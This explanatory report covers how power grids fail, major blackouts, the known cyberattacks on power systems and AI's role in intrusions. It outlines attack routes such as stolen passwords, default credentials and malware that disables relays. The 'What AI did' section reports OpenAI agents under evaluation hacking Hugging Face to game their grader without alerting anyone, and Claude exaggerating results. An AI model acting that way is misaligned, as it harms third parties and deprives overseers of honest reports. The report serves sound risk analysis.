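# AI-enabled cyberattacks and the chance of wide, long-lasting power grid failure

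## How does a power grid fail over a wide area?

A power grid is the network of generators, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that carries electricity from power plants to customers. Faults are routine and mostly local. For example, a storm may bring down a line and cut power to a few streets until a crew repairs it a few hours later. Occasionally a fault spreads and tens of millions of people lose power within minutes, but most of these blackouts end within a day or two. A wide-area, long-duration outage is one in which tens of millions of people lose power for about a week or longer.

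Cyberattacks have also cut power, but only locally and briefly, and people carried them out. AI agents, which are models that use tools to plan and carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction, can now do part of that work. Whether they make a wide, long blackout much more likely depends partly on the grid, because an attack is subject to the same physics that governs how accidental blackouts start, spread and end.

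### Balance, frequency and voltage

Supply on a power grid must match demand every second, although batteries and reservoirs can store some energy for later. A mismatch changes the grid's frequency, the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, which is normally 60 (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Generators slow down and frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. Large swings can break turbine blades, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into a failure that cut off 50 million people. The last defence is load shedding, in which automatic switches disconnect blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest. In most North American regions at the time, the switches disconnected the first block at 59.3 hertz and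 the last just above 57.5, the point at which generators disconnect to avoid damage.

Operators must also balance reactive power to keep voltage stable. Reactive power is the energy that motors, transformers and lines exchange to build up their electric and magnetic fields, and it does no useful work. A shortage makes voltage sag and can make it collapse, while an excess raises voltage until equipment disconnects or insulation fails. Reactive power travels only short distances on heavily loaded lines, so operators have to manage voltage locally.

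Frequency, by contrast, is common to a whole synchronous area, or interconnection, which is a region whose generators and lines run in step. The United States and most of Canada have three main interconnections, covering the east, the west and most of Texas. Continental Europe has one spanning many countries. Size is usually an advantage, since plants in one place can cover for a failure in another. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026), a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, credits interconnections with keeping almost all American blackouts from natural hazards short and contained. But a sudden, large imbalance anywhere in an interconnection spreads across all of it, as *Quantifying Improbability* (Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis, 2018) explains.

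Operators expect equipment to fail, so they follow the N-1 criterion, running the grid so that it can lose its most important line or generator at any moment without further failures. After such a loss, the North American rules in force in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to prepare the grid for another. Wide blackouts tend to start when the next failure comes sooner than that, or when operators do not know about the first.

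Much of the failure then spreads through protective relays. A relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the readings look dangerous. The common type on transmission lines divides voltage by current. A short circuit, such as a tree touching a wire, raises current and lowers voltage, so a low result makes the relay trip (disconnect) the line in a fraction of a second. But a healthy line carrying far too much power at low voltage can produce the same result. The relay trips that line too, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, and their readings worsen. This is a cascading failure, in which the loss of one grid element overloads or disconnects others. Generators have similar protection, and each one that disconnects worsens the power shortage. Without relays, though, the disturbance would wreck equipment that operators need to restore power.

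### The Northeast blackout of 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 built up over about two and a half hours and then spread in seven minutes. At 13:31 a generating unit on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie shut down, and the Cleveland-Akron area had to import more power. At about 14:14 the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility. The server that ran it failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. FirstEnergy's computer staff were working on the servers but did not know that the alarms had stopped, and for more than an hour the operators assumed that no alarms meant no changes on the grid. The regional coordinator that might have warned them, the Midwest Independent System Operator, had no working analysis tools for most of the afternoon. An analyst there had fixed one problem but gone to lunch without switching the tools' automatic runs back on.

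At 15:05 a 345-kilovolt line touched an overgrown tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. A second line hit a tree at 15:32, and a third tripped at 15:41 and stayed out of service. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, including a weaker 138-kilovolt network that began to collapse.

The cascade began at 16:05:57, when a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line. The line was overloaded and its voltage was low, which the relay could not distinguish from a distant fault, although there had been no tree contact or short circuit. Power for northern Ohio then had to flow through Michigan. Starting at 16:10:36, lines tripped across western Ohio and Michigan, and a huge power surge flowed counter-clockwise around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, where relays disconnected the lines carrying it. By 16:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the Eastern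 Interconnection with too little generation to meet its own demand, and it broke into smaller pieces, many of which lost power. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

About 10% of the interconnection's load lay in the affected area. The rest of the grid kept running, partly because disturbances weaken with distance and partly because dense, higher-voltage networks absorbed the swings. Most of New England separated from its neighbours and kept its power. Most of Québec also escaped because it joins the surrounding grid only through direct-current links, which pass power but transmit disturbances poorly. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that dropping 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped might have prevented the blackout, which cut 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much.

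The inquiry blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its operators' lack of awareness, its untrimmed trees and weak support from regional coordinators. Investigators also looked for sabotage, but found no evidence that malicious actors, or the worms and viruses then circulating on the internet, had contributed. Al-Qaeda reportedly claimed responsibility, but that claim did not fit the findings.

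### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 because voltage was too high. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe. Earlier that day, Spanish and French operators had damped two bouts of power oscillation, but their measures also reduced the load on some lines, which raised voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed ratio of real to reactive power, so they did not counter the rise. Some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required. Operators could lower voltage by connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to do so manually, and about 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32.

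At 12:32:57, about 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada. The disconnected plants stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and caused other plants to disconnect. Another 1,655 megawatts were lost between 12:33:16 and 12:33:17. Four seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Load shedding operated on both sides of the Spanish-Portuguese border but could not help, because disconnecting customers does not lower an excessive voltage. By 12:33:24, according to the preliminary chronology from ENTSO-E (2025), the Iberian system had collapsed. The rest of continental Europe was unaffected, except for a small area of France near the border.

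Somewhat more people lost power than in 2003, around 60 million according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, but they got it back far sooner. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

The expert panel found no single cause. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), emphasised that the accumulated events far exceeded what the N-1 criterion requires a grid to survive. But the Spanish government faulted the voltage control on Red Eléctrica's system, and the deputy prime minister thought earlier action could have avoided the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025). The government's investigating committee ruled out a cyberattack.

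In both blackouts, a local problem spread through equipment that nobody had tampered with, much of which worked as designed. Such a cascade can affect far more people than an attacker could through direct access alone. But it takes hold when the grid already has little margin, so an attacker must either wait for those conditions or create them.

### Why most blackouts end within days

Most power plants need electricity to run their pumps, fans, fuel handling and controls before they can start. After a total blackout, operators therefore restart the grid either with power from neighbouring grids that are still running or with a black start. A black start uses the few plants that need no outside supply, often hydroelectric stations or small diesel generators. Operators send power from one of these plants along an isolated line to start a larger one, reconnect customers in small blocks to keep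 supply and demand equal, and then join the powered sections together.

Spain and Portugal used both methods. A line from France was live again 11 minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco within about half an hour. Several Spanish hydro plants had begun black starts by about 13:30. Portugal's two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Stockton adds that Spanish operators repeatedly tried and failed to synchronise key sections of the grid. Newly restarted sections have few heavy spinning generators to steady the frequency, so one disturbance can force operators to start over.

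Neighbouring areas also still had power in 2003, and many customers had it back within hours. But more than two million in Michigan waited over 48 hours, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Even undamaged plants can be slow to return. The four reactors at Ontario's Pickering B station rejoined the grid between 22 and 29 August, one to two weeks after the blackout.

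Nobody has restarted an entire American interconnection from nothing, so estimates of how long it would take are judgements. The best-known estimate comes from a near miss in Texas in February 2021, when severe cold disabled gas wells, pipelines and power plants, and operators cut off customers on a large scale to save the rest of the grid. Bill Magness, who then headed the state's grid operator, said that after a total collapse "it could be weeks" before power returned statewide. Stockton argues that the much larger Eastern and Western interconnections would take even longer. He is advocating a new defence, splitting the grid into planned islands, and the Iberian recovery was much faster than one might expect from his argument. But Iberia had advantages that Texas would have lacked, above all a large neighbouring grid that still had power.

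A blackout could last for weeks if those advantages disappeared, most obviously if equipment were damaged. Relays normally leave generators and transformers fit to restart, but a destroyed large transformer can take a year or more to replace. Unlike an accident, an attacker who still had access to the control systems could also knock out each section as operators restored it. Restoration also depends on fuel and communications, which themselves need electricity. In Texas, the cold disrupted gas supplies and gas-fired plants at the same time. In 2003, Canadian nuclear stations had trouble getting timely updates on the grid's recovery, and the country's nuclear regulator could not immediately open its emergency centre because the building had no power.

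### Measuring breadth and length together

A blackout's size can be measured roughly in person-days, the number of people without power multiplied by the number of days they go without it. The figures below assume that everyone waited as long as the last customers to get power back, so they are upper bounds for the two real blackouts.

| Event | People | Days | Person-days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Iberia, 2025 | 60 million | 0.67 | 40 million |
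| Northeast, 2003 | 50 million | 4 | 200 million |
| Illustrative lower bound for a wide-area, long-duration outage | 20 million | 7 | 140 million |
| A very large case | 100 million | 7 | 700 million |

Power came back in stages, so the true totals were well below the ceilings. If people in the 2003 blackout went without power for one day on average, the total was 50 million person-days, about a third of the illustrative lower bound of 140 million. A person-day total can also mislead, because a million people without power for 140 days would reach the same bound. An outage therefore has to be both "wide-area", meaning it affects tens of millions of people, and "long-duration", meaning it lasts about a week or more.

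### The computers that run the grid

Industrial control systems are the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as generators, breakers and pumps. Operational technology, or OT, is the wider term for all hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, including the alarm software that failed at FirstEnergy. The main example on a grid is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). In a SCADA system, units at power plants and substations report voltages, power flows and breaker positions to a control centre, typically every few seconds to every few minutes, and carry out its commands to open or close equipment.

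Office IT handles email, billing and documents. Utilities try to keep it on a separate network from OT, with only a few guarded connections between them, so that an intruder who steals an employee's password cannot directly reach the breakers. The separation is rarely complete, because planners want live data from the grid and suppliers want remote access for maintenance. In 2004 the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force warned that links between SCADA and other networks had introduced vulnerabilities. It also found that some of the companies it examined controlled access loosely and updated software poorly.

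Congress later authorised mandatory reliability standards for the American bulk power system, and these now include cybersecurity rules. The standards do not cover everything that feeds the grid. Stockton points to the millions of small solar installations and batteries on local networks, many of them run by operators who are not subject to the cybersecurity rules.

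## What have cyberattacks on power systems achieved so far?

Hackers have cut off customers' electricity in only a handful of publicly known cases, and no cyberattack has come close to causing a wide, long-lasting outage. The largest outage with reliable figures left about 225,000 Ukrainian customers without power for up to six hours in 2015. AI has since played some part in hundreds of reported intrusions and frauds, a few of them aimed at industrial equipment, but nobody has shown that AI caused a power cut.

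### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over operators' computers at three local electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened breakers at about 30 substations. The standard account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American power industry's Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The intruders had entered the companies' office networks at least six months earlier through infected email attachments. They stole passwords, used them to reach the control systems and learned how each company ran its network. On the day of the attack, they also disabled equipment that relayed commands to the substations, erased data on computers and flooded a call centre so customers could not get through.

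Power came back in one to six hours because crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The attackers had not damaged any transformers or lines, and the local networks they hit carried too little power to disrupt the national grid. The control systems took far longer to repair, and staff ran substations manually in the meantime.

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a second attack disconnected a transmission substation near Kyiv that was supplying about a fifth of the city's demand at that hour. Engineers again restored power by hand, in about 75 minutes. This time the attackers used malware, now called Industroyer, that sent commands to the breakers automatically, so they didn't have to open them one by one from a hijacked workstation.

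The attackers may have wanted a much longer outage. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that they also tried to disable protective relays. Engineers would then have re-energised unprotected lines, and a surge could have destroyed equipment. Errors in the malware stopped this part from working. Slowik inferred the plan from the malware's design, and the plan depended on engineers restoring power as the attackers expected. If Slowik is right, the attackers understood that lasting damage matters more than open breakers, and their own mistakes kept the outage short.

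In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with both attacks and with releasing NotPetya, a worm that spread worldwide in 2017. Security companies call their unit Sandworm. The unit tried again in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security company ESET found a new version of Industroyer that the attackers had scheduled to open breakers at high-voltage substations. The attackers had been in the power company's network since February at the latest. A Ukrainian official said two million people could have lost power, but defenders caught the attack in time.

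Sandworm caused a power outage in Ukraine on 10 October 2022. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023) that the attackers had access to the victim's control system for up to three months and might have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. Neither Mandiant nor the Ukrainian government has published how many customers lost power or for how long. The attack's effect was small compared with that of the mass missile strikes Russia began the same day. About a week later, President Zelensky said the strikes had destroyed 30% of Ukraine's power stations.

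### Years of access without an outage

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment during a crisis or war, because many of the victims had little value for ordinary espionage. The Chinese government denies involvement. The security company Dragos found that the intruders had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and had taken information about how the utility operated its equipment.

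In August 2026, US authorities disrupted a yearslong China-backed hacking operation whose targets included power companies and the Department of Energy (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). The hackers worked through compromised internet-connected devices.

As far as anyone knows, the Volt Typhoon intruders never tried to turn the power off, so their intrusions provide little evidence of how large an outage they could cause. The intrusions also show that a patient attacker can prepare inside a utility for years without being noticed, and that the number of blackouts is a poor measure of how many attackers already have access.

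### Poland, December 2025

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 reached more sites than any of the Ukrainian attacks, but no customer lost power. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, describes coordinated attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attacks came during cold, snowy weather. CERT Polska compared them to arson because the attackers asked for no ransom and sought only to destroy.

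At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each site to the grid. They got in through remote-access equipment that lacked multi-factor authentication, then found many devices that still had their default passwords. They disabled the controllers that the grid operator uses to monitor and command each site. The operator lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating because generation did not depend on those controllers. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Analyses found that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

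The attack was at least partly automated. The attackers' tools damaged devices in the order of their network addresses, and when an attempt failed, they did not try the later addresses in that part of the network. This is how a simple script behaves, and CERT Polska did not attribute the automation to AI.

The large heat and power plant had shown signs of intrusion since March 2025. Somebody had searched its network for industrial systems and, in July, copied its database of user credentials. The pattern suggested that the same people returned late in the year, but investigators could not confirm it. On 29 December the attackers launched a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the plant's office network. It had started on more than 100 machines when security software detected it altering decoy files and blocked it. The attackers tried a modified version later that day, which also failed.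 The plant continued to supply heat.

More than seven months later, CERT Polska disclosed that the attackers had also reached a smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. There they did stop physical equipment, shutting down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, which interrupted its joint production of heat and electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The operators responded quickly and the outage at the plant was short. Recovery began at about 7:30 in the morning, while the intruders were still active in the network, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers breach Polish power plant* (2026).

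The investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got into the power plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their path from a wind farm too small to matter to the grid, through a private mobile-data network that the local grid operator used to reach remote equipment. The network's settings let unrelated devices communicate with one another. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack that had used this route, but believed such settings were common in Poland and abroad.

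Investigators agree that the attackers were probably Russian but disagree about which service they worked for. CERT Polska matched the attackers' infrastructure to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) links this group to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET and Dragos instead linked the attackers to Sandworm, the GRU unit behind the Ukrainian attacks.

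AI probably had a minor role in the attack on the manufacturer, which was outside the energy sector. The attackers used a different wiper there, and CERT Polska judged that a language model had likely written one of its functions. The function's style differed from the rest of the program, and it contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. It overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but so inefficiently that overwriting everything would have been faster.

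### Caracas and a British generator, 2026

Much of Caracas lost power early on 3 January 2026, as American forces arrived to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have", and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed Cyber Command among the units that supported the operation. American officials later told the *New York Times* that a cyberattack had cut power to most of the city for a few minutes, and that some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was captured had no power for up to 36 hours.

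The United States has not published a technical account or revealed how long it prepared. Venezuelan officials reported that strikes had damaged substations, so it is unclear how much of the longer outage came from hacking. The officials who spoke to the *New York Times* presented the quick return of power as a sign that the attackers were in control and could let the lights come back on once the raid no longer needed darkness. If so, the Caracas outage was what the attackers wanted that night, and it can't be used to estimate the most they could have done.

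Even less is known about the attack on a British power plant in July 2026. The *Sunday Telegraph* reported that hackers linked to Iran had forced the plant to shut down for four days. The British government confirmed only an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said that the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The government later briefed the heads of energy companies on how to protect their equipment, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

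Most other coverage rests on the *Telegraph*'s account, and SecurityWeek found almost no information from the official bodies that would normally provide it. The *Telegraph*'s sources said that the plant had reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. The *Irish Times* reported that the NCSC was understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators. Both could be true if the plant was too small to be regulated.

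Four days would be a long shutdown compared with the Ukrainian outages, but only one generator was out of action, and nobody reported customers losing power. Other plants could easily make up for the loss of a small one. The attackers' preparation time, the type of plant and the reason for the slow recovery are unknown.

### What AI did, and what people did

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and approved important steps such as moving from exploration to active intrusion.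 Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including searching networks, testing weaknesses and sorting stolen data, often making several requests a second. But Claude's reports exaggerated its findings and sometimes included passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

Anthropic could see its own model's activity, so its evidence of AI use is among the strongest for any attack. But the attack was part of an espionage campaign and had no known effect on physical equipment.

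An intrusion in Mexico came closer to such equipment. Around the turn of 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI models, mainly Claude, to break into several government bodies, including Monterrey's water utility. Dragos studied records of the attacker's use of the models and found that Claude had identified a system connected to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target and had helped with attempts to log in to it. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had gained control of any water equipment. AI had made it easier for someone with no evident industrial expertise to find a route towards the equipment, but an ordinary login barrier blocked it.

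Criminals use AI against industrial companies too. In 2026, Russian-speaking hackers used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms, according to *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms* (Satter, 2026).

AI agents have also carried out an attack that no human ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported in a newsletter summary of later investigations that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack and divided it into eight lines of work. They were looking for information that would help them trick the automated system that graded them. Some recognised that their evaluators had not intended the attack, but none alerted a human. The episode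 showed that agents can organise a large intrusion by themselves. It involved no industrial equipment, so it offers no evidence that they could handle the physical part of an attack on a grid.

The clearest official evidence of AI use against industrial equipment is an August 2026 warning from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into a widely used family of programmable logic controllers, the small computers that directly operate machinery such as pumps and valves. Energy was among the six sectors that the attackers targeted most. The scripts relied on public information and known weaknesses, and they worked against controllers that owners had left exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the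 technical expertise and time required" to produce such tools.

The attackers read data from controllers and also wrote data to them, possibly as a test or to prepare for later disruption. The five government agencies judged that the activity was probably persistent reconnaissance intended to make physical effects possible. They stated that AI had written the scripts but did not explain how they knew. They named no attacker and reported no outage, and no physical effects are publicly known so far.

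### Did AI help attack American water systems?

The July 2026 attacks on American water systems are harder to classify. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 100 affected facilities, 30 of them in Minnesota, while Help Net Security described a coordinated attack on more than 30 community utilities. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in some towns the hackers changed the water pressure and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Unlike most of the AI-assisted campaigns, these attacks had physical effects.

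The evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial. Sabin reports that the devices in the August advisory played a key role in the water attacks. Markus Mueller, a security executive at Nozomi Networks, told Sabin with medium confidence that the same group was behind the water attacks and the British shutdown. His judgement is about who the attackers were, not which tools they used. The advisory does not mention the July attacks and mainly describes preparation.

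AI use remains a suspicion in both the July 2026 water attacks and the British shutdown. The number of water facilities might point to AI, because working through so many small utilities would take people a great deal of effort. The Center for AI Safety cites an analysis along these lines by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. But hackers have reached many sites before without any known help from AI. The United States alleges that CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran, compromised at least 75 devices across several infrastructure sectors in 2023. The group later used ChatGPT to research industrial controllers, OpenAI reported in 2024. This makes it plausible that Iranian hackers used AI in July 2026, if they were responsible.

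### The incidents compared

The table separates confirmed AI use from suspected use. "None known" means that no public evidence of AI use has emerged, though the attackers may still have used it.

| Incident | Attacker | Preparation | Physical effect | Time to restore | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Russian military intelligence | At least 6 months | About 225,000 customers lost power | 1–6 hours | None known |
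| Ukraine, December 2016 | Russian military intelligence | Not firmly established | About a fifth of Kyiv's demand cut | About 1¼ hours | None known |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | Russian military intelligence | Since February or earlier | None; defenders stopped it | – | None known |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Russian military intelligence | Up to 3 months in the control system | Outage of undisclosed size | Undisclosed | None known |
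| Volt Typhoon, disclosed 2023–24 | Chinese state | At least 5 years at some victims | None | – | None known |
| Poland, December 2025 | Russian; service disputed | Possibly 9 months | Contact lost with 30 farms; one turbine stopped | Short, for the turbine | Likely, in code used on a manufacturer |
| Caracas, January 2026 | United States, by its officials' account | Undisclosed | Most of the city lost power | Minutes; up to 36 hours in places | None known |
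| Britain, July 2026 | Reportedly linked to Iran | Unknown | One small generator stopped | Reportedly 4 days | Suspected |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Undisclosed | None | – | Confirmed; most tactical work |
| Monterrey, 2025–26 | Unidentified | Unknown | None | – | Confirmed; much of the intrusion |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Suspected Iranian | Unknown | Pressure changes in some towns | Undisclosed | Suspected |
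| US industrial controllers, August 2026 | Not named | Ongoing | None reported | – | Stated by US agencies; writing scripts |

In every case in the table where customers lost electricity, the attacker was a state engaged in an armed conflict or a military operation. None of these cases is known to have involved AI.

### Has AI changed the number, speed or effect of attacks?

Reports of AI-assisted attacks are rising quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI's role in them is also growing. The database classes AI as having carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 (about 45%) of the 2026 cases. Of all 289 cases, it rates 146 as confirmed, 110 as having strong evidence and 33 as suspected.

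These figures do not measure how much AI has added to the number of attacks. They are counts of published reports, and investigators now look for AI use more often. Many of the early entries are frauds that used faked voices or video, which have little to do with breaking into a power company. The database also includes attacks in which hackers used AI for something they could have done without it.

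Other counts conflict. Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-sponsored groups using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of a Bloomberg report. The groups mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is less capable than the best American ones but cheap to run and less likely to refuse requests. In Britain, the NCSC had counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in its most recent annual review, and in April 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, described the number as "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. These findings could both be true if AI has multiplied attempts but not yet serious successes. The British count is a better guide to severity because it covers only incidents that mattered nationally.

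Too few attacks have affected power equipment to show a trend. The incidents in Poland, in Caracas and at the British generator all happened within about seven months, and the table lists the same number for the previous ten years. But each had an obvious political trigger: Russia's confrontation with Ukraine's allies, the operation against Maduro and the American war with Iran. These triggers would be enough to explain the increase without AI.

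There is better evidence that AI speeds up parts of an attack. Anthropic observed this directly in the espionage campaign, and the American agencies reported it for scripts aimed at controllers. Mueller told Sabin that hackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals to attack it successfully. AI can now do much of that reading.

Nobody has yet documented an attack on a power system that AI made faster from start to finish. Preparation was already getting faster without AI. The attackers who struck Ukraine in 2015 spent at least six months in their victims' networks, while Sandworm may have needed only two months to develop the industrial part of its 2022 attack. AI also can't shorten the months that attackers may spend waiting for a war or a cold spell after they gain access.

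So far, no evidence confirms that AI has changed the physical effects of these attacks. The water attacks might become an exception if investigators establish that AI helped with them, but even those disruptions were limited. The power attacks stayed small because Ukrainian crews could close breakers by hand, the Polish farms supplied too little of the country's electricity, and the attackers in both countries did not destroy equipment that would take months to replace. These limits had little to do with the attackers' skill at writing code. AI could help attackers overcome the Polish limit by letting them reach many more sites at once. It would help less with the other two unless it also helped them damage machinery or keep operators out of their own systems.

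British officials still describe the main danger as a future one. The NCSC said in an April speech and again in May that the threat from hostile states was growing. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an estimate by NCSC chief Richard Horne that such states were behind about three-quarters of the more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. In November, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on that infrastructure within two years. It said long-standing weaknesses and a habit of buying "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed.

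### The historical base rate

Four publicly known cyberattacks have cut off customers' power in the eleven years since December 2015, if the American account of Caracas is correct. That is about one every three years. None caused a widespread, long-lasting outage.

The largest outage from a cyberattack with reliable figures is still the one in Ukraine in 2015. If each of the 225,000 customer accounts affected served two and a half people, and all of them were without power for six hours, the outage amounted to about 140,000 person-days, a thousandth of the illustrative lower bound for a wide-area, long-duration outage. The Caracas outage is harder to measure because nobody has published how many people were in the neighbourhoods that waited up to 36 hours for power. Five minutes without power for three million people would add up to only about 10,000 person-days.

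Accidents have caused far more disruption than cyberattacks. The Iberian blackout of 2025 caused up to 40 million person-days without power, almost 300 times the total from the cyberattacks in Ukraine. Large accidents also attract false or unproven claims of sabotage, which can make cyberattacks seem to have achieved more than they have. For instance, Iran has been accused of causing a blackout across most of Turkey in March 2015, but European grid operators investigated and traced it to lines that overloaded while others were out of service.

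Eleven years without a catastrophe is a short record. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time would have been about 90%. At 5% a year it would have been 57%, and at 24% a year about 5%. The record therefore makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is only weak evidence for 1% over 5%, a large difference when deciding how much to spend on protection.

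Almost all of these attacks also happened before AI could do much of an attacker's work, and the attackers may not have wanted a national blackout. The April 2022 attempt failed because defenders found it, whereas Volt Typhoon's hackers appear not to have tried to cause an outage. Neither led to an outage, but only the first is evidence that such attacks are difficult. Estimating the chance of a much larger outage requires working out how many plants and substations an attacker would have to disable, and for how long.

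## What would it take to keep 100 million people without power for a week?

No hacker has caused a blackout anywhere near this large, so researchers have used scenarios to work out what it would require. The best-known one comes from *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In it, University of Cambridge researchers imagined an attack that wrecks 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. They meant it as a stress test for insurers, not a forecast.

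### The Lloyd's scenario

In the scenario, a hired team gets malware into more than 100 power-plant control rooms and leaves it dormant for months. Protective relays prevent an attack in 57% of those control rooms. But one control room often runs several generators, so the attackers can still reach more than 70 generators, and on a July day they burn out 50 of them. The region has 676 generators larger than 100 megawatts, and the Cambridge researchers estimated that it would start to black out after losing 18,000 megawatts, about 9% of its summer peak demand. Losing the 50 generators sets off a cascading blackout across 15 states and Washington, D.C., similar to the cascade in 2003.

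The researchers calculated three versions. "Average days" is the time without power averaged over everyone in the region.

| Version | Generators damaged | Time until 90% have power | Average days without power | Direct losses | Lost economic output over five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard, faster recovery | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.8 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Standard, slower recovery | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.1 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
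| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.8 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

Later summaries have mixed up these figures. Fortune (2015) described a blackout of about four days, even in the $1 trillion version. Microgrid Knowledge's *The Time Has Come to Gauge the Financial Risk* attributed the $1 trillion loss to 50 generators. In the original, four days is roughly the average wait in the mildest version, and the $1 trillion loss takes 100 generators and a four-week recovery. The cost depends mostly on duration. The two standard versions have the same number of wrecked generators, but the slower recovery more than doubles the loss.

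According to Lloyd's, recovery takes so long because power companies are afraid to reconnect their undamaged plants. They don't know what destroyed the other generators and would rather lose revenue than more generators. The damage alone does not explain the delay. The region uses 951 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 109,000 megawatts, and its July peak was 194,000 megawatts. Without the lost 18,000 megawatts, the remaining plants could still meet average demand once they had restarted, though there might be rolling blackouts on hot afternoons.

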